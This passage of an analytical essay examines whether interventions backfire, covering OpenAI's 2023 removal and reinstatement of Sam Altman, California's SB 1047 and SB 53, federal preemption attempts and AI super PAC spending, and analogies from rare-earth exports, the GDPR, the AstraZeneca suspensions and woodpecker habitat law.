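The reaction to Altman's removal followed all the steps seen in countries under sanctions, including the silencing of internal critics. Sutskever joined the campaign to reverse his own decision, and Murati kept quiet about the evidence she had supplied. This was unusually damaging because the board's case depended on them.

The board reversed Altman's dismissal in less than a week, but the departing directors did not get their seats back, and everyone had now seen how such a dispute would end.

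### Which of the board's powers survived

The board still had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive. WilmerHale found that the old directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Taylor said the review had concluded that they acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

It is much less clear that a later board could use this power against Altman. When he returned, the board had three members, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and only D'Angelo had voted to remove him. In March 2024 Altman regained his own seat and three more directors joined, with backgrounds in philanthropy, corporate law and technology. Campbell testified that she was concerned the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors who had left. Any director considering dismissing Altman would also have to expect another mass threat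 by employees to leave, so the board could effectively use the power only once.

Microsoft gained some influence over OpenAI, but no control. It received a seat as a non-voting observer and proposed 13 or 14 candidates for the new board, but OpenAI initially chose none of them. Nadella also objected to two other candidates because of their ties to Google and Amazon. He said Microsoft could have done nothing if OpenAI had ignored its recommendations.

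On paper, the board's access to information improved. OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, tightened its conflict-of-interest rules and created new board committees. These changes address the old directors' complaint, since they had depended on screenshots passed along in secret. A hotline would have given Murati or anyone else a safer way to report the same things, but it would not have helped the directors act on what they heard.

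The board has also changed. By the time of the trial, eight people sat on the non-profit's board, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the for-profit company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, whose main role on the non-profit's board was to chair the safety committee.

### What would have happened anyway

The effect of the removal should be judged against how the board of 16 November 2023 would have changed without it. Altman was already trying to remove Toner, and a board of six would have needed new members before long. The critics might have lost their majority within months without ever using it, or they might have negotiated over the new seats and kept a few directors who were willing to question Altman. They would probably have lost influence gradually, but after the removal they lost almost all of it immediately.

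Sutskever's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 is the later event easiest to trace to the crisis. He had lost his board seat after trying to dismiss the company's CEO, and this very likely influenced his decision to leave. He testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, which may be true, since he soon founded one.

Jan Leike left the same month. He had co-led the superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems much more intelligent than people under human control. He said that management would not give the team its promised resources, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in recent years. OpenAI then disbanded the team. In late 2024 it also dissolved Campbell's group, the AGI readiness team, which studied how to prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Campbell testified that about half of the group left the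 company rather than take other jobs there.

Leike and Campbell both describe the shift towards products as a trend over several years. Anthropic's seven founders had also left OpenAI well before the crisis. Altman's dismissal probably hastened the end of the superalignment team, which might have lasted longer if Sutskever had still been a director who could argue for it. It is harder to blame the dismissal for the closure of the readiness team a year after Altman's return. Closing a team also does not show that all of its work stopped, since OpenAI offered members of the readiness team the chance to look for other roles.

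The restructuring of 2025, which turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, would probably have happened in some form anyway, because training frontier models costs enormous sums. Sutskever, no ally of Altman's by then, likened the difference large-scale funding makes to that "between an ant and a cat". The old board was also in place in 2023 when Microsoft invested $10 billion and improved its financial position in the company. David Schizer, a specialist in non-profit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that in both that deal and the later restructuring the non-profit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. If he is right, the old directors had not strongly resisted commercial pressure even before they lost their seats. They might still have won better terms in 2025, though by then the attorneys general of California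 and Delaware were also involved.

The removal probably backfired when judged by the board's own aim. Altman became harder to dismiss, and most of the directors who had been willing to challenge him left sooner than they otherwise would have. Better reporting rules partly offset this entrenchment. The evidence that the removal reduced safety work at OpenAI is weaker, because most of the decline in that work had causes that came before the removal.

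### The argument that it did not backfire

One can argue that the board had very little to lose, because the crisis revealed a weakness that already existed. The board couldn't replace one executive, although before November 2023 a reasonable outsider could have believed that a non-profit board with no financial stake could stop OpenAI in an emergency. A board that failed in a dispute about candour would most likely also have failed in a dispute about a dangerous and very profitable model, when investors and staff would have pressed harder. Toner and McCauley drew a wider lesson in 2024, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

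This seems largely right about the old board's strength, but it goes too far if it means the board had no influence. Directors who cannot win a public fight may still get concessions in private, because a chief executive would rather avoid the fight. This influence depends on uncertainty about who would win, and the five days between Altman's removal and his return ended that uncertainty.

The removal also led to scrutiny that OpenAI would otherwise have escaped. Sutskever wrote his memo because the directors were considering dismissing Altman, and a court later made him answer questions about it for hours. Murati, Toner and McCauley described under oath how OpenAI's leaders treated its board and its safety reviews. Toner testified that OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial live. Musk would probably have sued over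 the for-profit structure anyway, but much of the most revealing testimony concerned the dismissal. So far, the scrutiny has brought more knowledge about OpenAI than control over it, since the jury found for Altman and he still runs the company.

A dispute in October 2026 gives mixed evidence about the episode's longer-term effect on OpenAI's culture. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote an open letter to its safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the abruptness of their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI defended the decision by alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). But the three also write that, until the previous week, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that 394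 OpenAI employees signed the July call for a capacity to pace AI development. If that is accurate, Altman's return had not silenced the company's safety staff almost three years later. The researchers had reason to be bitter, so their concession counts against the bleakest accounts of 2023.

### Whether better preparation would have changed the result

WilmerHale found that the board acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no notice, did not complete an inquiry and never gave Altman a chance to answer its concerns. With a few more weeks, the directors could have questioned the colleagues named in the memo and hired outside lawyers to check the screenshots. They could also have asked Murati before the vote whether she would explain the decision to the staff. If she had refused, they would have known that they had no credible successor and could have stopped before removing Altman.

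A fuller public explanation might have helped most. A documented account of false statements to the board could have given people like Campbell, who were already worried about safety, a reason to wait. It would also have answered Nadella's first question, whether the board had found fraud or a security problem. The announcement ruled out neither, and Altman's supporters were free to supply their own explanation.

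Sutskever's reason for secrecy is still partly convincing. Every additional person who knew about the plan could have warned Altman, who might have removed Toner or rallied the staff before the vote. Telling Microsoft was especially risky. It had invested billions of dollars in a company that Altman ran successfully, so Nadella might have taken Altman's side a week earlier than he did.

Even if the board had prepared the dismissal carefully, Microsoft could still have offered everyone a job, as it did, and shares would have been just as valuable to the people who held them. Keeping Altman out would therefore have been difficult even with a much better case. For a well-prepared board, a compromise was more realistic. Altman would have stayed but accepted an independent investigation, new directors he had not chosen, and a rule requiring management to report safety reviews directly to the board.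 The directors could have asked for these terms while they still had four votes and Altman did not know how the staff would respond.

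## AI safety legislation and the opposition it raised

OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret because they feared Altman would organise against it, but legislators have to work in public. A bill is public for months before a vote, which gives the companies it would restrict time to hire lobbyists and find allies. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and the governor vetoed it that September. Less than a year later, AI investors and executives launched a political fund of about $100 million to campaign for light regulation. Some people who want AI regulated fear that ambitious bills like Wiener's backfire by creating a well-funded opponent.

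A bill backfires if the law ends up weaker than it would have been had nobody proposed the bill. A veto, a hostile campaign, or evidence that a more modest bill would have done better does not by itself show that this happened.

### Why safety rules attract organised opponents

Suppose a safety rule would cost five labs $50 million each and save each of California's roughly 40 million residents an average of $10 in damage from AI accidents. The rule is worth having because its $400 million benefit exceeds its $250 million cost. But a lab can sensibly spend millions on lobbyists to avoid a $50 million cost, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon campaigning to save $10. Five companies can also coordinate far more easily than 40 million people.

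In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik (2022) lists concentrated costs among the features of a policy that give people a motive to mobilise against it. He adds that they also need the means to organise, and that influential allies help. In American politics, a group that loses in one place has many others where it can look for more sympathetic officials. AI companies had money and trade associations, and if they lost in California they could turn to Washington.

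Patashnik defines policy backlash as widely noticed resistance to a change, or an attempted change, in policy. The resistance to SB 1047 easily qualifies, but backlash in this sense differs from backfire, because a law can meet loud resistance and survive. SoRelle (2025), reviewing Patashnik's book *Countermobilization*, objects that such a broad definition may include ordinary interest-group politics. That objection applies well to AI, because a company that lobbies against an expensive rule is doing what companies normally do and would probably have lobbied against a milder one too.

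A reaction by organised groups is also different from a change in public opinion. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, tested the common warning that courts would turn the public against gay people by moving too fast. They randomly assigned 2,402 people to read an invented news story about a court legalising gay marriage, a legislature doing so, a gay pride parade or, as a control, gun policy. Reading about gay rights did not make people more hostile, even among evangelical Christians. Since an invented story might be too weak to anger anyone, they also compared opinion before and after two Supreme Court rulings in June 2013, and again found no backlash.

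In 2010, Iowa voters removed three judges whose court had legalised gay marriage the year before. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Elite Mobilization*, examined campaign contributions and voting patterns in that election and attribute the result mainly to organised opponents who mobilised people already on their side. They acknowledge that other researchers found support for gay rights falling after some earlier rulings, so the evidence is mixed. If they are right about Iowa, people who intervene can suffer a serious defeat without losing public support. Such a defeat is easier to recover from than public hostility, because organised opposition can also push the other side to organise.

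### SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. It required developers, before training such a model, to have a way to shut it down completely and a written safety protocol with tests for dangerous abilities. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and a new Board of Frontier Models would oversee the rules.

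Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that it would harm university research and openly shared models. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

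Many of these critics of SB 1047 would never have had to comply with it. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, from a campaign for the bill, argued that most start-ups would have few or no new duties and that leading labs were already doing similar safety tests voluntarily. The critics had a better argument about open models, which anyone can download and modify. The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, but the developer also had to take reasonable care over what other people might do to the model, and anyone with a downloaded copy can try to remove its safeguards. A cautious lab might therefore have stopped sharing its best models, which would have hurt researchers and start-ups that build on them. The bill would have directly burdened only a handful of companies, but those companies gained allies because many more people had reason to fear its indirect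 effects.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models according to their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also promised that "California will not abandon its responsibility", and set up a working group, led by Li and others, to propose a better approach.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The working group reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from that September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a dozen ways legislators had narrowed the bill since July "to address opposition concerns". The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 before and after those cuts, using the committee's earlier analysis for the July draft.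 The fines shown for SB 1047, taken from *Guide to SB 1047* on Mowshowitz's blog, apply to violations that lead to harm.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Allowed, if the lab explains why | Allowed, if the lab publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Lab says whether it has it | No specific duty |
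| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Developers with revenue over $100 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |

SB 53 kept the requirements to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, along with the protection for whistleblowers. It also requires large labs to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But a lab that honestly reports a dangerous model can still release it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the largest fine is only 0.2% of that amount.

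SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, but it should be compared with what California would have passed if SB 1047 had never existed. By that comparison, the failed bill probably helped. Newsom created the working group in response to it, and the group's report gave legislators a text to work from. Li's part in writing the report made it harder to dismiss as the work of campaigners. Anthropic supported SB 53 outright. California might have passed a transparency law anyway, since other governments were considering similar rules, but probably not as soon.

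Although the committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch", two business groups opposed it and three others demanded changes. The ambition of SB 1047 is therefore unlikely to explain most of this resistance. The fight over SB 1047 may still have taught the industry how to weaken the next bill, and the cuts to SB 53 are consistent with that.

### The attempts to override state laws

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to put a similar one in the annual defence bill failed in December.

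President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depends on the courts and on how much states want the money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

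New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Much like SB 1047, the bill would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul still signed it about a week after Trump's order, but only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. They dropped the ban and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act is still stricter than California's law on reporting, giving labs 72 hours rather than 15 days to report most safety incidents. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

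In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in the House that would override state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group called it too weak in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft does include the audits that California had dropped nine months earlier. Overriding state laws would therefore not necessarily lighten frontier labs' overall duties, though it would stop states from adding new ones.

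### Leading the Future and Public First

The industry also used super PACs to try to influence who sits in Congress. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national set of rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave the network $25 million, and that Greg Brockman and his wife were also among its biggest donors.

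A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on the condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary of June 2026, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

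By the standard applied to safety campaigners, Leading the Future achieved at best a partial success. Its money may have kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The campaign may still have worked as a warning to legislators elsewhere, but election results would not show a bill quietly dropped to avoid the same treatment, just as counts of sanctions miss those that succeed as threats.

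The networks then became more cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

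On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Democrats won control of Congress. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculates that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That figure reflects crypto's spending more than AI's, since crypto supplied $170 million of the two industries' $250 million. Most Republicans whom Public First supported lost too, so the results reflect a bad year for Republicans at least as much as voters' views on AI regulation. Many people also oppose data centres because of their effect on electricity bills, so opposition to them does not imply support for safety tests. But there is no sign that bills like SB 1047 turned the public against regulating AI.

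After the elections, states still had their own AI laws, and Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard and oversee the industry more strictly.

### Whether the bills created their own opponent

One interpretation is that SB 1047 and the RAISE Act frightened the industry into building a permanent political operation that will now fight every safety law. Another is that the industry would have built it anyway, and that the ambitious bills made transparency rules look moderate by comparison.

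The timing supports the second reading. Leading the Future launched eleven months after the veto of SB 1047, but less than two months after the Senate refused to override state laws. It also copied the method of Fairshake, a crypto super PAC funded partly by Andreessen Horowitz, which had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to punish candidates who favoured strict rules and reward those who did not. And by 2025 states were considering hundreds of AI bills on matters such as hiring, deepfakes and chatbots, so the industry had plenty of reasons to want one national law. The safety bills do seem to have influenced the choice of targets, since writing the RAISE Act made Bores an obvious one, and they may have persuaded some donors to give more.

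It is harder to show that the bills moved the middle ground. New York and California both ended up with transparency laws after considering stricter ones, but legislators might have settled on transparency without them, because the leading labs already published safety plans voluntarily. Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings:

- Leading the Future's early appeals to donors. If they dwell on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, the safety bills probably raised much of the money. If they mostly complain about dozens of unrelated state laws, the money would probably have come anyway.
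- What companies asked for before and after SB 1047. A firm that opposed all frontier rules in 2023 and accepted published safety plans in 2025 has moved, although it may have done so because AI had become more capable.
- What happens to AI bills in other states. If legislators weaken or drop them more often where the super PACs spend heavily than in similar states where they do not, the opponent is costing safety something that election results miss.

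Even if the first reading is correct, SB 1047 has backfired only if the damage outweighs its contribution to SB 53. The largest potential damage is an override by Congress. Suppose that without SB 1047, California would have had a 40% chance of passing a law like SB 53, and Congress would then have had a 10% chance of overriding it. California would have had a 36% chance (0.4 × 0.9) of having such a law in force. Since California did pass SB 53, on these invented figures SB 1047 leaves the state worse off only if the chance of an override is now above 64%. The threshold would be lower if we also counted the laws of New York and other states, which an override would remove too, and higher if Congress replaced the state laws with a national law of similar strength.

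## Irreversibility and abruptness: effects that outlast the action

Many interventions allow no second attempt. A researcher who resigns in protest can rarely return to the lab a year later with the same access. By contrast, after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, legislators could write a narrower bill and try again. An action is irreversible to the extent that its effects persist after the intervener withdraws it, and irreversibility is usually partial. A lab can lift its ban on a customer in an afternoon, but by then the customer may have signed a three-year contract with a rival.

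### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines decisions about developing wilderness, which nobody can restore afterwards. If people are likely to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, because a government can use the new knowledge only if it has not yet built on the land. The OECD defines this extra value, a kind of option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

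Suppose a dam would be worth 60, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Building now yields 60, and never building yields an average of 50. A government that first finds out what the valley is worth will build if the answer is 0 and preserve the valley if it is 100, for an average of 80. Waiting is therefore worth 20 more than building now, minus the value of the electricity people go without in the meantime, but it gains nothing if nobody studies the valley.

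Harm can be irreversible too, so this is not a general argument against drastic action. A government can relax a pollution limit if the pollution turns out to be harmless, but a poisoned lake may never recover, so option value favours acting early. The same is true when a lab is about to publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, because the lab can publish them later but cannot collect the copies once it has. Dismissing a chief executive is more like building the dam, because the intervention itself is hard to reverse. When both the intervention and the harm are irreversible, the intervener has to estimate how large each one is.

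### A power that works only once

Suppose a safety board has one chance to force strict testing on its lab. Success would be worth 100 and failure would cost 50 in lost influence. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected value of acting is

*100 × p − 50 × (1 − p)*

If the board acts today, with few allies and a hurried explanation, *p* is 0.4 and the expected value is 40 − 30 = 10. If it prepares for three months, *p* rises to 0.7 and the expected value is 70 − 15 = 55. The difference is 45, so the board should wait unless the expected harm from waiting exceeds that. Acting today is still better than never acting, which may be why a hasty intervention can seem reasonable to the people planning it.

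That test is hard to meet, because acting today would prevent the harm of the next three months only if the action succeeded. With a 40% chance of success, that harm would have to exceed 112.5 for the board's expected loss from waiting to exceed 45.

Preparation can be valuable even if it doesn't improve the odds. Suppose the chance of success is 0.7 if a senior executive will defend the decision and 0.1 if she won't. She is equally likely to say yes or no, so the average is still 0.4. A board that acts without asking her has an expected value of 10. A board that asks first will act only if she agrees. Acting with her support has an expected value of 55, and she agrees half the time, so asking first is worth 27.5.

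The target may also take the power away while the board prepares. If the board would lose nothing else, waiting is still better as long as the board has at least an 18% chance of keeping the power. If it would also lose as much influence as in a failed attempt, the required chance rises to 57%. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, and people who dislike confrontation can always persuade themselves that another month of preparation would help.

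### China's rare-earth exports to Japan

A restriction can push buyers to find new suppliers, whom they keep after it ends. In September 2010, after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stalled. Manufacturers need these metals for strong magnets and many electronic parts, and China produced almost all of the world's supply. China denied that it had imposed an embargo.

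Eugene Gholz explains in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* why the episode did less damage than people feared. The restriction was hard to administer, the market adjusted quickly, and supply could grow elsewhere. Investment and better technology then made producers outside China more competitive. Japan helped finance one of them, the Australian company Lynas, which kept mining long after Chinese shipments resumed. Even after China withdrew the restriction, Japanese buyers knew it might do the same again.

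Events in 2026 suggest that this effect was real but limited. In January, China tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with military uses, after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made remarks about defending Taiwan. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reports that, according to Chinese trade data, China has exported no dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths used in high-performance magnets, to Japan since the controls tightened. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Japanese customs figures, put Japan's imports of dysprosium raw material from all suppliers at 13 tons in the first half of the year (*Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%*, 2026). That was less than a fifth of what Japan had imported a year earlier, despite more than fifteen years of trying to depend less on China. Sugiyama and Suzuki's *Corporate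 Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (2026) reports that by July, company filings showed the shortage of critical minerals starting to affect the wider Japanese economy.

The difference lies in how hard each material is to replace. The new mines mostly produce the more common rare earths, and few companies outside China can separate the heavier ones, such as dysprosium. Japan plans to test seabed mining at a depth of 6 kilometres in February 2027 (The Straits Times, *Japan to test rare earth mining 6km underwater in February 2027*, 2026). Such an expensive project would be hard to justify if Chinese supplies were reliable.

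The 2010 restriction probably weakened China's hold over Japan, but much less than accounts from the following decade implied. Some of the new mines would have opened anyway as demand for magnets grew. The important question for an intervener is how long the target would need to build a substitute, which is also the main point in dispute about American export controls and China's chip industry.

### European privacy law and Google's rivals

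A rule can also change which companies dominate a market. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies use personal data, took effect for businesses on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. Most websites rely on outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. Each vendor receives some visitor data and so adds to the website's legal risk.

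Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors that more than 27,000 websites used during 2018, browsing as if from France. A week after the deadline, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. To see who had lost business, they used a standard index of market concentration, which adds up the squares of all the market shares:

*concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …*

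If four firms each have 25% of a market, the concentration index is 2,500. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, it is 5,200. In that first week, the index rose by 17% for web vendors as a whole and by 25% for advertising vendors. Websites had mostly kept the largest vendors. Among those that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen slightly.

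By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to about their levels before the deadline, but advertising, the part of the industry that regulators scrutinised most, was still 6.3% more concentrated.

The recovery is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. Websites had been adding vendors at about 6% a year before the GDPR, so a return to the old level still left them below that trend. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw that nobody was enforcing the rule. A market might not recover from a rule that regulators did enforce. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Even websites whose visitors were outside the EU, and which the law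 did not bind, reduced their connections to vendors.

The GDPR did not backfire in this market by its own standard, since fewer companies received people's data, at least for a while. But it harmed competition, because Google gained a larger share of a smaller total.

The websites chose Google, perhaps because they thought a large vendor was less likely to get them into legal trouble. A hospital liable for its AI supplier's mistakes might choose the best-known lab for the same reason. Exempting small labs from safety duties, as California's SB 53 does, would not prevent the hospital from making that choice.

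### The AstraZeneca suspensions

Trust can take longer to recover than customer numbers. In March 2021 European regulators were investigating blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, with 30 known cases among about 5 million recipients. Three Nordic countries suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and most of the EU followed within days. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries soon resumed using it.

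The polling company YouGov asked people about the vaccine's safety in February and again during the suspensions, and reported the results in *Perceived safety drops substantially in France, Germany, Spain and Italy*. It repeated the question a month later, in *Pfizer and Moderna vaccines seen as safe across all nations studied*.

| Share who thought the AstraZeneca vaccine safe | Late February | Mid-March | Mid-April |
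|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 43% | 32% | 34% |
| France | 33% | 23% | 23% |
| Italy | 54% | 36% | 48% |
| Spain | 59% | 38% | 54% |
| Britain | 81% | 77% | 78% |

Confidence in the vaccine mostly recovered within a month in Spain and Italy, but hardly at all in Germany and France. Britain never suspended the vaccine, and opinion there barely changed even though the clots were in the news. This suggests that the suspensions themselves caused some of the loss of confidence. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had already given more doses of the vaccine than any other European country, and many people there knew someone who had received it.

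The damage was mostly confined to one product. People considered the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines as safe in March as they had in February. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) found in weekly surveys from across the EU that the share of people unwilling to take any COVID-19 vaccine rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspensions. The increase then largely faded. It came from people with little trust in science, while those with high trust hardly reacted.

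Actual vaccination seems to have changed even less. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 European countries that paused the vaccine with nine that did not. In the countries that paused, first doses of any vaccine were about 0.5% lower and full vaccination was about 1.5% lower, but chance could easily explain both differences.

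This comparison could miss harm that crossed borders. *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (2022) found that people became less willing to be vaccinated partly because of suspensions in other countries, and those suspensions would affect both of Jain and Lorgelly's groups. Vaccines were also scarce that spring, so a dose one person refused could usually go to someone else. Even so, the studies give little support to the many experts who warned that a pause would undermine the whole vaccination campaign.

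The vaccine pause probably did little lasting harm because it was short and ended with a clear ruling. In Luxembourg and nearby areas, willingness to get vaccinated was falling sharply before the regulator's statement and largely recovered after it, according to *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (2022). In Denmark, where the government stopped using the vaccine in April, the share of people who thought it was safe fell from 42% to 25% in a month.

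Some of the lasting distrust was also reasonable. In April, 12 of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study stopped giving the vaccine to younger people because of the same rare clots. If a regulator suspends an AI model that turns out to be dangerous, lasting distrust of that model is a benefit. Distrust does harm when the model was safe, or when the distrust spreads to the regulator and safer products.

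### Warning and surprise

An action is more abrupt the less warning, preparation and public explanation precede it. Abruptness is separate from irreversibility. The AstraZeneca suspensions were abrupt, but most countries ended them within about a week. The EU gave businesses two years' notice of the GDPR, which is still in force.

When an intervener gives warning, the target can use the time to make the problem worse. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird of the American South, nests in old pines. Under the Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage the habitat of endangered birds on their land, but they may cut down suitable trees if no birds live there. In the mid-1990s, protecting enough forest for one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber, so owners with a colony on neighbouring land had a reason to cut their trees before the birds arrived.

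In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) tested whether owners acted on this incentive, using records of 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990 and controlling for the age, value and type of the trees. An owner with a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of felling it in those six years if there were no woodpeckers within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171 colonies. Lueck and Michael suspect that a few owners changed their plans drastically while most did nothing. They estimate that owners felled between about 5,000 and 15,000 acres early, which under ideal conditions could have housed 25 to 76 colonies. The region with the most woodpeckers had only 371 colonies in 1990.

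These figures do not show that the Act backfired, because it also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from felling their trees, and Lueck and Michael could not estimate how much forest that saved. The link with nearby colonies was also too weak to rule out chance when they counted only colonies within 5 miles, possibly because some plots that close were already protected. But *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, by Zhang, also found that owners near the birds were more likely to cut.

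A public announcement can set off the same race. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) reports that owners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, began cutting down mature pines in 2006 after the US Fish and Wildlife Service told residents it had found woodpeckers nearby. Lueck and Michael describe a larger rush in 1999, after the state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners drained 15 to 20 times their usual yearly amount. An AI lab that expects a licensing law could likewise publish its model's weights before the law takes effect.

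Surprise prevents such a race, but it creates other problems. OpenAI's directors had kept their plan secret, and when the staff revolted they had no allies and no prepared explanation. Surprise can also make an action clumsier than intended, as happened with the US export order to Anthropic in June 2026.

Giving warning is riskier than acting abruptly when the target can gain by doing something irreversible before the action takes effect. The target might fell a tree, publish a model's weights, or destroy records that an investigator is about to request. If the target has nothing to gain by moving first, warning does little harm and may make the action unnecessary, as threats did in many of the trade disputes that Drezner studied.

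Surprise is the greater danger when an intervention's success depends on people who have not yet taken sides, such as employees, investors, courts or allied governments. A board that dismisses a chief executive, for example, needs the staff to keep working, while a regulator that can switch off a product by itself needs little help on the first day.

Some interventions face both dangers at once, but several measures can reduce them. An intervener can begin with a short, reversible freeze and announce its reasons and a decision date the same day. Most of the AstraZeneca suspensions roughly followed this pattern. Legislators can apply a rule to what companies did before it took effect, so that nobody profits from rushing to act before the deadline. The GDPR applied to personal data that companies already held, and Johnson and colleagues found no sign of a rush. About three quarters of the fall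 in vendor use came within two days of the deadline, despite two years' notice.

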